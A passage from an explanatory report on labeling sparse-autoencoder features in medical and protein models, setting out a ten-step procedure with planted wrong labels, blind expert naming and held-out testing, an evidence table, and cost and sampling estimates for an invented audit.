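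A simulation can sometimes test an idea that no database contains. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga, 2026) studied a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies (small antibody fragments) can withstand. The model's features pointed to some amino acids that weren't known to stabilize these proteins, and simulations of replacing selected ones supported the idea that they do. The closest equivalent in medicine would be to compare a feature with later laboratory results or gene activity that the model never saw.

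### A labeling procedure

These methods fit together in roughly the following order:

1. Train the autoencoder at least twice and note which features reappear.
2. Match features to existing databases or measurements, and treat a good match as a candidate label.
3. Draw a random sample of features for experts to label, and separately add any that the decision depends on. Only the random sample can be used to estimate the error rate for the dictionary. If 30% of the labels in a random sample of 200 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%.
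4. For each feature, collect examples from its whole range of activity and inactive examples that resemble the active ones. Set some aside for testing.
5. Mix in random panels, features from an untrained network and repeated items.
6. Have two experts name each feature separately, before they see any suggestion. Let them answer "unknown", and ask how confident they are.
7. Test every candidate label, including any written by a machine, on the examples set aside, and score it with F1 or correlation. If experts will also rate labels, include planted wrong ones.
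8. Adjudicate when the best-scoring labels mean different things, and check a random sample of the labels that experts agreed on.
9. If the decision depends on what the feature does to the model's output, switch it off and see what changes.
10. Publish each label with its test score, the data used for the test, and whether the feature reappeared. If no label clearly beats the planted wrong ones, record the feature as unknown.

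The published confidence in a label should rest mainly on its test score, because experts' own confidence may not separate good labels from bad ones. In *DILA*, experts were nearly as confident about summaries of dense units, many of which had no clear theme, as about summaries of sparse features. Researchers should still record experts' confidence so they can check whether it predicts the score. An audit should never treat a feature as harmless because its meaning is unknown.

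Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Step | Tested on model features | Borrowed from medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | Yes | – |
| Matching to databases | Yes, for proteins and heart tracings | – |
| Random panels and untrained networks | Yes, but mostly with machine raters | – |
| Planted wrong labels | Only to check scoring formulas | Similar to planting wrong AI suggestions |
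| Repeated items | No | Yes, from studies of pathologists |
| Naming before seeing a suggestion | No | Partly, from trials of suggested diagnoses |
| Testing on new inputs | Yes, though rarely with experts | – |
| Adjudication | No | Yes |
| Switching features off | Yes | – |
| Confidence and "unknown" | Confidence only, with little sign that it helps | Yes |

Most decisions don't need every step. A researcher browsing for ideas can use machine-written labels with automatic test scores, because a wrong label wastes only a little time. If researchers will use the labels to choose which features to examine more closely, having one expert name the features blind and a machine test the names is probably enough. The full procedure makes sense when someone intends to switch off a feature in a working medical system or cite labels as evidence that a model is safe.

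In the invented audit, having two doctors judge 90 cases for each of the 115 flagged features would take about 170 hours. Doing this for all 2,000 features would take 3,000 hours. The auditor could check the flagged features this way and then a random sample of the other 1,885, four of which are harmful. A sample of 100 would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the four. If the sample contained no harmful features, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 3% of the unflagged features, or about 55, are harmful.
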